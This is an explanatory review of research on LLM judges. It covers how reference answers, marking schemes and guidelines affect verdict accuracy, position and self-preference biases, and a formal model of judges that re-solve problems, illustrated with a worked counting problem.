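# Giving an LLM judge reference answers or privileged information: effects on verdict accuracy and on recognising correct reasoning that ends in a wrong answer

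## What a judge can be shown, and what counts as a correct verdict

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three uses: measuring how good a model is, supplying the reward while a model trains, and picking the best of several responses to show a user.

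The judge is often an ordinary model with a suitable prompt. According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), that prompt typically contains the user's question, one or more responses, the criteria for judging them and, optionally, extra context such as a reference answer (the correct final answer to the question). With a reference, the judge can compare answers instead of working out for itself whether a response is right, on a question it may not be able to solve.

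The reference answer's effect on how the judge assesses the reasoning is less clear. A model usually writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought) before it answers, and good reasoning sometimes ends in a wrong answer. Having the right answer might help a judge recognise such reasoning, or it might lead the judge to mark the response down just because the final answer is wrong.

### Grading one response or comparing two

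In single grading, the judge sees one response and returns a verdict on it. In the simple version that Badshah and Sajjad (2024) use in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, the prompt contains the question, the response and the reference answer, and the judge returns "True" or "False" with a brief explanation. In other set-ups, the judge returns a score.

A pairwise judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or, in some set-ups, declares a tie. Researchers were already giving pairwise judges a reference in 2023. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) links pairwise judging with collecting preferences, and single grading with work that needs an absolute mark, such as feedback to students. A pairwise verdict is only relative, so the winner may also be wrong. For some purposes this is useful, because the judge can rank two failed attempts.

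In pairwise judging, the verdict can depend on which response comes first. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark for LLM judges, showing each pair in both orders. Swapping the order changed between 32% and 50% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. The judges ran without randomness, and repeating 100 of the comparisons in the original order changed no verdicts, so the swap caused the changes. On the pairs that flipped, the verdict in the original order was right 47 to 51% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 60 to 69% on the stable pairs.

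Much stronger judges are inconsistent too. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, where all the responses came from one model and differed little in quality.

Subtracting a fixed bonus for first place would not correct this position bias either, because the favoured position varies between studies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026), which uses a different dataset, reports that the same model favoured the second response and that Claude Haiku 4.5 did so much more strongly.

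The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and average. Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *Gained in Translation*, do it with a formula that amounts to this:

score of A against B = ½ × (P(judge picks A when A comes first) + P(judge picks A when A comes second))

If the judge gives plain verdicts, each probability is 0 or 1. A response that wins from both positions scores 1, and one that loses from both scores 0. If the judge merely follows position, both responses score 0.5 and the pair counts as a tie. Averaging therefore removes the advantage of position, but it can't identify the better response when the judge follows only position. It also doubles the number of judgments. In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) grade each pair eight times, alternating the order.

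### From general guidelines to a full solution

Zhou and colleagues call anything that the judge receives and the judged models do not "privileged information". A judge with such information is a privileged judge; one that sees only the prompt and the responses is a reference-free judge. The information comes in several kinds, and they differ in how much of the problem they give away. Take a short problem:

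*How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5?*

| Kind of information | What the judge would see | What remains for the judge to do |
|---|---|---|
| General guidelines | "Prefer responses that justify each step. Do not reward length." | Solve the problem, then assess both answer and steps |
| Marking scheme | 1 mark for counting the multiples of 3; 1 for the multiples of 5; 2 for removing the overlap; 1 for the final answer. No marks for examples alone. | Find each step in the response and check its numbers |
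| Reference answer | 47 | Compare the last line; assess the steps unaided |
| Reference solution | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. The 6 multiples of 15 belong to both groups. 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. | Compare step by step, and allow for other valid routes |

The ordering from least to most revealing is loose, because a marking scheme can reveal far more than a final answer does. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) give a marking scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It awards seven points at four checkpoints, each of which names a step of the proof. It also caps the score at 5 if a key lemma is flawed and lists moves that earn nothing, such as merely stating theorems. Anyone with that scheme has most of the proof, whereas the problem has no final answer to reveal because it asks for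 a proof. Ma and colleagues test judges with both the scheme and a reference solution, with either one, and with neither.

The source of the information also matters, because a "reference" can be an official answer or another model's attempt that the experimenters trust. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a response generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its reference. Ma and colleagues had a language model write the marking schemes from reference solutions, and their experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be reasonable and of high quality.

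### Where the term comes from

The phrase "privileged information" is older than LLM judges and used to describe help for a learner. Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, begin by observing that human teachers add explanations, comments and comparisons to the correctly labelled examples they give. In standard machine learning, the learner receives pairs (*x*, *y*), each made up of an example and its label. The newer set-up adds the teacher's extra information, *x\**, to each pair, so the learner receives triples (*x*, *x\**, *y*).

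*Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of predicting, before an operation, how a patient will be doing three weeks after it. For past patients, the hospital also has records of complications during and after surgery. Those records can help a learner find a better rule, but they don't yet exist for a new patient when the prediction is made. The information is called privileged because it is available during training but not at test time. Vapnik and Izmailov say that with an ideal teacher, 320 training examples could give an error guarantee of the same order as 100,000 examples without one.

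Work on LLM judges uses the term "privileged information" in a different sense. The judge sees the reference when it gives its verdict but isn't trained on it, and the model being judged doesn't see it. The mathematical guarantees for the original sense concern how quickly a learner improves with more examples, so they don't show that a judge will make good use of a reference. The two senses come closer together when a privileged judge supplies the reward for training another model, as in the work of Sutawika and colleagues. The reference then helps that model learn, through the judge, and the model must later manage without it.

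### Sound reasoning, right answers, and the two mixed cases

Here are four responses to the counting problem.

The first reproduces the reference solution: 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The reasoning is sound and the answer is right.

The second adds 33 and 20 to get 53. This counts the numbers in both groups (15, 30, 45 and so on) twice, so the reasoning is flawed and the answer is wrong.

The third takes 7/15 of 100, because 7 of the first 15 numbers qualify, and rounds 46.67 to 47. The answer is right, but the method is invalid. For the numbers from 1 to 4, it gives 2, but only the number 3 qualifies. Models do produce responses like this. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists similar numerical coincidences, along with cruder cases, such as a solution that derives *x* = −827 from a wrong equation and simply writes the correct value, *x* = 73, on the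 next line.

The fourth response reasons correctly until the last line, where it writes 53 − 6 = 46. Sound reasoning can also end in a wrong answer if the model derives 47 but copies it out as 74, or gives the answer in a form that the checking program cannot read. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) has one category for solutions that reach the correct answer but then fail to commit to it, and another for solutions with a correct plan and a calculation mistake. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, attributes most wrong answers by several recent models to calculation slips, and finds that conceptual errors become more frequent as the problems get harder.

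The answer key can also be wrong. If the key said 53, a correct solution would be marked wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions for testing models, and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

Researchers define sound reasoning differently, so they differ on whether it can include a slip such as "53 − 6 = 46". Yeadon and colleagues look for the first step that commits to a false claim, and they count a false sum as one. Of their 237 model-written solutions, 130 were right and free of error, 24 were right but contained an error, and 83 were wrong. All 83 count as containing an error, so under this definition no solution with a wrong answer is sound. The marking scheme in the table deducts only one mark for the same slip, giving the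 response that ends in 46 a score of 4 out of 5. The rounding response, which has none of the required counts, earns 1. A check of the final answer alone would rank the rounding response higher.

Because of that reversal, giving partial credit requires a judge that can read the steps. Zhou and colleagues point out that a rule-based grader that looks only at the final answer cannot give credit for reasoning.

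Judging the reasoning behind wrong answers also matters for training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries each problem several times and receives a reward for each attempt. If it answers correctly 2% of the time and makes eight attempts per problem, all eight will be wrong on about 85% of problems. When the reward depends only on the final answer, those eight attempts earn the same reward, so the model can't learn from the differences between them. Sutawika and colleagues face this difficulty with languages in which a model has seen little text and seldom answers correctly. They propose using a pairwise judge with an English reference solution to rank the failed attempts. This works only if the judge can tell better reasoning from worse when every answer is wrong.

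### Measuring the judge

Verdict accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that match the label the experimenters treat as true. When the judge chooses between two responses, guessing gives 50% accuracy on average, so 60% is only modestly better than guessing.

In single grading, accuracy can flatter a judge badly. Suppose experts mark 100 responses and find 80 correct and 20 incorrect. A judge that answers "correct" every time agrees with them on 80 and has an accuracy of 80%, without having read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

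κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

Here P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the judge and the experts gave verdicts independently, each at their usual rates. For the judge that always answers "correct", both are 0.80, so kappa is 0.

Suppose instead that the judge does read the responses. It passes 75 of the 80 correct ones, but also 15 of the 20 incorrect ones. It agrees with the experts on 75 + 5 = 80 responses, so its accuracy is again 80%. It marks 90% of the responses correct and the experts mark 80% correct, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23, where 1 would be full agreement. This judge is slightly better than one that passes every response, even though both have an accuracy of 80%.

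Both measures are only as good as their labels, and two kinds of label are in use. Some labels identify which response has the right final answer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), for instance, includes a dataset whose label shows only whether the final answer is correct. Other labels identify which response has the better reasoning, which someone has to judge by reading the steps.

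The two labels agree for many pairs. The full solution is better than the response that stops at 53 under both labels, and a judge with the reference answer could reach the correct verdict just by looking at the last lines. High accuracy on such pairs is therefore weak evidence that the judge followed the argument. The labels disagree for the pair made up of the slip that ends in 46 and the lucky rounding that ends in 47, so which verdict counts as "correct" depends on the label the experimenters chose.

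The comparison of 46 with 53 best tests whether a judge recognises correct reasoning. Both answers are wrong, so the judge cannot choose between them by matching them to the key and has to recognise that only one response removed the overlap. But it could still choose correctly just because 46 is closer to 47. Experimenters can control the final answers more tightly with grafted responses, which join the reasoning of one response to the final answer of another.

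## A formal model of judging without an answer key

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose in *Competence, Not Accuracy* that a judge with no answer key relies on its own ability to solve the problem. On their account, a judge grading the counting problem without a key would work out its own answer and check whether the response agrees with it. They wanted to know when such a judge could replace the answer key in systems that improve a language model by rewriting its instructions. These systems normally score answers against a key and keep each new version of the instructions only if it scores higher.

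### Three assumptions

Suppose that a question has *k* possible answers, one of which is right, and that the judge grades a single response. The formal model assumes the following:

1. The judge forms an internal answer, which is right with probability *c*. This answer does not depend on the response.
2. If the internal answer is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the *k* − 1 wrong answers.
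3. The judge accepts the response if its final answer equals the internal answer, and otherwise rejects it.

The judge therefore accepts a correct response whenever its internal answer is right. To accept an incorrect response, it must be wrong itself (probability 1 − *c*) and also land on the same wrong answer (probability 1/(*k* − 1)). This gives:

P(accept a correct response) = c

P(accept an incorrect response) = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

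With four options and *c* = 0.6, the judge accepts 60% of correct responses and about 13% of incorrect ones. With *c* = 0.25, it accepts 25% of each, so its verdicts carry no information. For *k* options, the two acceptance rates are equal when *c* = 1/*k*, the success rate of blind guessing. Chen and colleagues propose checking that a judge's *c* is above 1/*k* before relying on it.

### From one response to two

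Chen and colleagues model single grading, and the pairwise version below is not in their paper. It keeps their first two assumptions but changes the third, so that the judge picks whichever response matches its internal answer, or picks one at random if neither does. For example, the counting problem could be a multiple-choice question with the options 46, 47, 50 and 53. One response correctly chose 47, and the other chose 53.

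| Judge's internal answer | Probability | With k = 4 and c = 0.6 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47, matching the right response | c | 60% | Right |
| 53, matching the wrong response | (1 − c) / (k − 1) | 13.3% | Wrong |
| 46 or 50, matching neither | (1 − c)(k − 2) / (k − 1) | 26.7% | Right half the time |

Adding the first row to half of the last gives the chance of a correct verdict:

verdict accuracy = c + (1 − c)(k − 2) / (2(k − 1))

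For *k* = 4, accuracy is about 73% when *c* = 0.6 and exactly 50% when *c* = 0.25. With free-text answers, *k* is effectively unlimited and two wrong answers rarely match, so the formula approaches (1 + *c*)/2, or 80% for *c* = 0.6. The coin toss also models a judge that chooses by position when it has no better basis, provided the experimenters average over both orders.

Chen and colleagues measure the probability that a judge scores a random correct response above a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. This is the AUC (area under the curve), on which a judge guessing at random would score 0.5. Under the three assumptions, the AUC is ½(1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)), which is the pairwise formula rearranged.

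A judge with a correct key no longer has to solve the question. If it matches answers reliably, it gets every such pair right, and its gain over judging unaided is:

gain from the key = (1 − c) × k / (2(k − 1))

With four options, that is 50 percentage points at *c* = 0.25, 27 at *c* = 0.6 and 7 at *c* = 0.9. A key should therefore help most on questions the judge can rarely solve.

*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports results that broadly fit that prediction. The researchers measured how often each of 12 judges could solve a set of questions, then had it compare a right response with a wrong one, with and without the correct answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the judges solved 31 to 72% of the questions, and having the answer raised their verdict accuracy by 24 to 37 points. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they solved 60 to 97% and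 gained 3 to 27 points. Eleven of the 12 gained more on GPQA than on MATH. However, the judges matched responses to the answer imperfectly, and their accuracy on GPQA with the answer ranged from 73 to 95%.

### Measured against the formula

Random noise in the scores pulls the AUC towards chance, and mistakes shared by the judge and the judged model lower it further, so Chen and colleagues treat their formula as an upper bound. They tested it with Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku as judges of responses by Haiku. To estimate *c*, they had each judge solve the questions unaided and counted a failure to finish as a failure to solve. This convention matters a great deal, because Sonnet was right on 84% of the GPQA-Diamond questions it finished but only 63% of the full set.

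Chen and colleagues also had to separate judging answers from recognising easy questions. Correct responses are more common on easy questions, so a judge that gives high scores to every response to an easy question will seem to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even if it doesn't read them. Where they had several attempts at the same question, they compared right and wrong responses only within that question. On factual questions, this lowered Sonnet's AUC from 0.86 to 0.74.

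| Questions | Judge | c | Upper bound | Observed AUC | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, 5 options | Sonnet | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.49 | Within questions |
| Factual, free text | Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.74 | Within questions |
| Factual, free text | Haiku | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.63 | Within questions |
| GPQA-Diamond, 4 options | Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | Across questions |
| GPQA-Diamond, 4 options | Haiku | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.79 | Across questions |

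Four of the five results satisfy the bound. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the exception, Haiku's result. The comparison across questions may have inflated it, or seeing a response may have helped Haiku solve the question, in which case its real *c* while judging was higher than the measured one.

This test is fairly easy to pass, because a judge can fall below an upper bound for many reasons. Haiku also solved more of the factual questions than Sonnet but judged them worse, so *c* alone does not determine which judge is better. The collapse on research mathematics is better evidence, and it recurred with four open-weight judges. They solved only 8 to 21% of the mathematics questions, with AUCs between 0.31 and 0.57, and 33 to 80% of the factual questions, with AUCs between 0.67 and 0.80. Two of the factual AUCs, 0.75 and 0.77, exceed the formula's bound of about 0.67. But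 they too come from comparisons across questions, and the inflation that Chen and colleagues measured on factual questions is large enough to explain the excess.

Data from Sun and colleagues can be used to check the pairwise formula directly. On GPQA, 11 of their 12 judges were less accurate than the formula predicts from their solving rates. One, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, solved 60% of the questions, almost the same share as in the worked example. Its verdict accuracy was 46%, while the formula predicts 73%.

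Part of the shortfall is because judges don't always use what they can work out. Averaged over three question sets, the 12 judges misjudged between 14% and 37% of the questions they could solve. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly solved a problem whose answer is 10. When it then judged two responses to that problem, it criticised the correct derivation in one and preferred the other, which answered 4. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to models solving problems less well while they judge, whereas Chen and colleagues expected seeing the response being judged to help, at least on recall questions.

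A training experiment by Sun and colleagues also suggests that solving and comparing are separate skills. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its own solution before each verdict. Verdict accuracy on questions with checkable answers fell from 56.7% to 53.4% when they rewarded only the solution, but rose to 62.5% when they rewarded only the verdict and to 65.5% when they rewarded both.

More direct evidence that judges re-solve problems comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers read the written reasoning of judges that graded single responses without a reference, and found that the judges tended to write their own solution and compare the response with it. When judges rejected correct responses to hard problems, their own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of cases. Re-solving therefore causes some wrong verdicts, but most of these rejections must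 have had another cause, or a mistake that the analysis missed.

### Checking without solving

Chen and colleagues limit their model to questions with a single answer, judged without a marking scheme or outside evidence. They accept that it underrates a judge that can make a quick check, such as testing the units, trying a boundary condition or verifying one step of a proof. In the counting problem, a judge can try the numbers from 1 to 15. Five are divisible by 3 and three by 5, but only seven are divisible by 3 or 5, because 15 is in both groups. The judge can then reject the method behind 53 without working out 47.

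How often such checks exist depends on the subject. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine kinds of task and measured how much more often answers were right after a judge had filtered them. Filtering helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics. A judge can check a finished Sudoku by going through its rows, columns and boxes, even when solving it takes a long search. Filtering helped less with questions that depend on factual or specialist knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. The re-solving model suits these questions best.

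Checking a solution can be easier than writing one, even in very hard mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to open-ended problems, and human annotators decided which steps were correct. All three models judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly.

### Shared mistakes

The first two assumptions imply that a judge and a response agree on a wrong answer only by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

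With that figure in the pairwise formula (*c* = 0.6), the judge's internal answer matches the wrong response with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 instead of 0.13, and verdict accuracy falls from 73% to 68%. The judge also has to solve more than 37.5% of the questions to beat chance, up from 25%.

Judges also see the reasoning in a response, and it can mislead them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The formal model cannot account for this difference, because in it the chance of accepting a wrong response depends only on *c* and *k*. Under the formal model, that chance should be close to zero for free-text answers, but the judge accepted 83% of the stronger model's wrong solutions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues also found that weak models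 make more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, whereas a strong model can carry an early mistake through an otherwise coherent argument.

Choosing a different kind of judge helps somewhat. Lu and colleagues found that judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, and that judges from another model family usually filtered answers better. Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because judges also share mistakes with one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that ten judges supplied about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

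### When both answers are wrong

The formal model reduces each response to its final answer, so it cannot represent the quality of the reasoning. For example, one response removed the overlap but then made a slip and answered 46, while another left the overlap in and answered 53. A judge that works out the correct answer, 47, finds that neither response matches and picks one at random. Even a judge that solves every problem (*c* = 1) therefore scores 50% on such pairs.

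Giving the judge the answer 47 does not change this, because neither response matches it. The key could still remove a bias. A judge that omits the overlap will get 53 and prefer the worse response, because that response makes the same mistake. With the key, that judge would reject both responses and return to 50%.

A reference solution gives the judge more to compare. The response that ends in 46 has all three of the solution's counts (33, 20 and 6), and the one that ends in 53 lacks the 6, so comparing steps favours the first. Chen and colleagues similarly predict that a judge will do slightly better when it sees a response's full reasoning instead of only the chosen option, because the intermediate steps give it more points to check. But a judge that compares steps too literally may reject a valid method. For example, a response could count the 53 numbers divisible by neither 3 nor 5 and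 subtract that count from 100, which uses none of the reference's three counts.

The argument against giving a judge only the final answer applies to judges that only compare final answers with the key. A more capable judge could work backwards from the key, notice that 53 is too high by 6, and recognise 6 as the number of multiples of 15. Preferring the response whose answer is closer to 47 would be less reliable, because it would rank a careless guess of 48 above a response that derives 47 but miscopies it as 74.

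## Comparisons of the same judge with and without a reference

The formal model predicts that a correct key helps a judge most on questions it can rarely solve. Experimenters can test this by keeping the judge and the responses fixed and adding a reference to the prompt. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave their judges reference answers written by GPT-4 for maths and reasoning questions. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the references for 40 such questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. They corrected the references and added 160 new questions with human-written references.

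### References written by experts

The new questions, called BFF-Bench, cover business and finance. Financial professionals wrote each question and its worked solution from scratch, which took about an hour per question. One question asks how a lease affects a company's accounts for 2023. The company leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year of the lease. The reference spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, which gives an expense of $7,875 for the nine months to December. Only $3,000 has been paid by then, so the other $4,875 is recorded as owed. A judge that doesn't apply this rule could easily accept a response that records just the $3,000.

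Six models each answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three people marked each response as correct or incorrect, counting it as incorrect if any part was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict and formed 604 pairs from the rest, each with one correct and one incorrect response. Every judge compared each pair in both orders, and a changed choice counted as a tie.

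The table gives Cohen's kappa between judge and annotators, first without a reference and then with the human-written one. The last two columns split the pairs by whether the judge had answered the question correctly when it was being tested itself.

| Judge | All pairs | Judge had answered correctly | Judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 → 0.85 | 0.51 → 0.86 | 0.28 → 0.80 |
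| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 → 0.87 | 0.48 → 0.91 | 0.27 → 0.80 |
| Phi 4 | 0.45 → 0.77 | 0.60 → 0.83 | 0.22 → 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.17 → 0.50 | 0.34 → 0.65 | 0.10 → 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.17 → 0.56 | 0.12 → 0.53 | 0.16 → 0.52 |

For a judge that never tied, a kappa of 0.47 would mean an accuracy of about 74%, and 0.85 would mean about 93%.

The three strongest judges gained more from a reference on questions they had got wrong, as the formal model predicts. GPT-4o gained 0.52 on those and 0.35 on the others. For Yi and Qwen, the gain was no larger on the questions they had got wrong. Under the formal model, a judge should gain nothing on questions it can solve, but every judge gained a good deal on the questions it had got right. One possible reason is that judges often fail to use what they can work out, which Sun and colleagues found evidence for. Another is that a judge that solved a question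 once might not solve it again. The references also contain the full working, not just the final answer, which may help too.

Krumdick and colleagues conclude that judges without a reference agree closely with experts only on questions the judges can answer themselves. This slightly overstates the judges' agreement with experts. GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it had answered correctly was 0.51, well short of close agreement, and Qwen did no better on the questions it could answer than on the ones it couldn't.

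The experts also had the reference solutions when they marked the responses to the finance questions. This probably matters little when a question has one right answer. But when it's debatable whether a response is complete enough, a judge with the same solution shares the experts' standard, which may explain some of the extra agreement.

Judges with a reference do more than pick the response worded more like it. Krumdick and colleagues tested this by letting simple similarity measures choose between the two responses. ROUGE, which counts overlapping words and phrases, reached a kappa of 0.26. The best measure, an OpenAI embedding model that represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, reached 0.38. The worst LLM judge with a reference reached 0.50. The judges may still do little more than match final answers, because none of these measures picks out the final answer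 and checks it. Every pair also has one correct and one incorrect response, so the experiment can't show whether a reference helps a judge recognise the better of two failed attempts.

The embedding model's 0.38 is also more than double the figures for Yi and Qwen without a reference. For a weak judge, having the reference matters more than understanding the responses.

Krumdick and colleagues say that a small model with a human reference can judge better than a larger model without one. In single grading, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 with the human reference, while GPT-4o scored 0.52 with a reference it had written itself. In pairwise grading, Qwen scored 0.56, compared with GPT-4o's 0.47 without a reference and 0.64 with its own. Each pairwise score has a margin of error of about 0.07, so neither pairwise difference is reliable.

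### Guidelines, captions and reference answers

Zhou and colleagues tested several kinds of privileged information, some of which contain no answer. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which the judge has to pick the response people preferred, they gave the judge guidelines on what to look for. Accuracy rose from 88.1% to 94.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 82.1% to 88.0% for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both gained most on difficult chat prompts, where Pro rose from 80.6% to 89.7% and Flash from 63.5% to 77.2%.

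These figures probably overstate how much guidelines would help on new questions. For the ordinary chat and safety categories, the researchers took 20 rated responses per subset, had Gemini Pro turn them into guidelines, and used the guidelines on every prompt in the same subset. The judge therefore had a summary of how people had decided cases much like the test cases, perhaps including some of the test cases themselves. This overlap can't explain the whole gain, because the guideline for the difficult chat and reasoning categories was written by hand. But that guideline was written for those categories, where the trick prompts test for something that is easy to state and that a model tends to miss.

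Their second experiment, on Vibe-Eval, did use reference answers. Vibe-Eval has 269 questions about images, each with a reference answer written by a person. For every question, Zhou and colleagues paired a response from Gemini Pro with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and about five people rated how much better one was than the other. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the judge's ratings and the average human rating. The correlation is 1 if both rank the pairs in the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

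| Added to the judge's prompt | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.280 | 0.275 |
| Guidelines | 0.283 | 0.317 |
| Image caption | 0.323 | 0.346 |
| Caption and guidelines | 0.357 | 0.385 |
| Reference answer | 0.492 | 0.571 |
| Reference and caption | 0.508 | 0.582 |
| Reference and guidelines | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| All three | 0.578 | 0.638 |

Most of the improvement came from the reference answer. Adding a detailed caption of the image then helped very little, presumably because the reference already contained the relevant information from the image. Guidelines barely helped Flash without the reference, but added 0.08 when it had the reference.

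An individual human rater reached 0.55, so Zhou and colleagues say that their judges outperform individual people. This comparison is weaker because the human raters also had the reference answers, so the average rating the judge has to match was made with the reference. In one passage, the researchers also describe having a model write the guidelines from the human ratings of each Vibe-Eval prompt, which are the ratings the judge is then scored against. The reference answers came with the dataset and don't have this problem, so the rise from 0.275 to 0.571 is safer to rely on.

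Zhou and colleagues also looked at which mistakes remained. They counted how many of Gemini Pro's errors a given bias would account for, such as a preference for longer responses:

| Bias | Share of errors without privileged information | Share with it |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring the longer response | 73.3% | 63.6% |
| Preferring its own response | 43.3% | 45.5% |
| Preferring markdown formatting | 20.0% | 9.1% |

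They conclude that privileged information reduces the biases towards length and formatting but does little about self-preference. However, their percentages are shares of the judge's errors, and the total number of errors also fell. The percentages match 22, 13 and 6 out of 30 errors without privileged information, and 7, 5 and 1 out of 11 with it. If those were the counts, errors in favour of the judge's own response fell from 13 to 5, in line with the rest. It's also unclear that Gemini Pro had much self-preference to begin with. Each pair contained one of its own responses, so even an impartial judge would make a fair share of its mistakes in Gemini's favour.

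Krumdick and colleagues measured self-preference in single grading instead, and their result is more encouraging. Judges passed incorrect responses more often when the responses were their own. This gap was particularly large when the judges had no reference, and a human reference narrowed it.

### How the prompt tells the judge to use the reference

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested references on five datasets of requests with no single right answer, covering instruction following, conversation and summarising. Each item is a pair of responses with a human preference between them. GPT-4o wrote the reference responses, and 11 weaker open-weight models judged each pair in both orders.

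Their headline result is that average accuracy rose from 72.3% to 79.1%. But the two figures come from different prompts, and the reference is only one of the things that changed. Shi and colleagues also ran prompts from earlier work with and without a reference, which makes it possible to separate the two effects:

| Prompt | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| From LLMBar | 72.3% | 74.0% |
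| From HREF | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| Written by Shi and colleagues | 73.7% | 79.1% |

The two older prompts supply the reference with little guidance on how to use it, and the gain is about two points. The new prompt, RefEval, presents the reference as effective and factually correct. Its instructions are to check the facts in each response against the reference, compare how closely each response matches it, and discourage content that goes beyond it. With those instructions, the gain over the researchers' own reference-free prompt is 5.4 points. This is their fairest figure for the effect of a reference with instructions for using it, because the full 6.8-point gain also includes the benefit of a better basic prompt.

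In Vibe-Eval, too, a reference helped more when the judge had guidelines to focus on correctness, although the way those guidelines were made weakens the comparison.

Shi and colleagues also tried a prompt that asks the judge which response is more similar to the reference in meaning and style. It reached 77.7%, only 1.4 points below RefEval. So on these datasets, a judge can get much of the benefit of a reference by preferring whichever response is more like GPT-4o's. This works if people also tend to prefer such responses. It would fail on a good response that took a different approach, and we can't tell from average accuracy how often this happened.

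The reference also increased agreement between two judges, from 76.6% of verdicts without a reference to 81.4% with RefEval. Shi and colleagues see this as the benefit of a shared standard. Accuracy rose too, which agreement alone wouldn't show, because a misleading reference could lead all the judges to the same mistake.

### Generous marks without a reference

When a judge grades one response at a time without a reference, it tends to be too lenient. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, studied this in three languages. They first tested what each judge knew about the task it would grade. Then they had it mark responses as correct or incorrect, varying whether and where the prompt included the reference answer.

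Chalamalasetti and Vajjala found that LLM judges gave credit to incorrect answers when they had no reference. Adding the reference changed as many as 85% of verdicts in some settings, though changes that large were not typical. A changed verdict isn't necessarily a better one, but when they compared the changes with human annotations for a subset of responses, most moved toward the human judgment. They recommend grading a sample with references to find out how lenient a judge is before using it without them.

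Other experiments show the same leniency. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models rate responses to 5,000 prompts and found that the ratings clustered near the top of the scale, which it attributes to most responses looking strong in isolation. *Beyond Consensus* (2025), a study of feedback on students' incorrect programs, also reports a strong positive bias in recent models, which are good at recognising correct answers.

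*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to tell. In three separate runs, a judge that saw only this fluent, sensibly cautious reply found nothing wrong with it. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The passages aren't privileged information, because the system being judged had them too, but a judge without them has the same difficulty as one without a reference answer, because nothing in the reply itself reveals the error.

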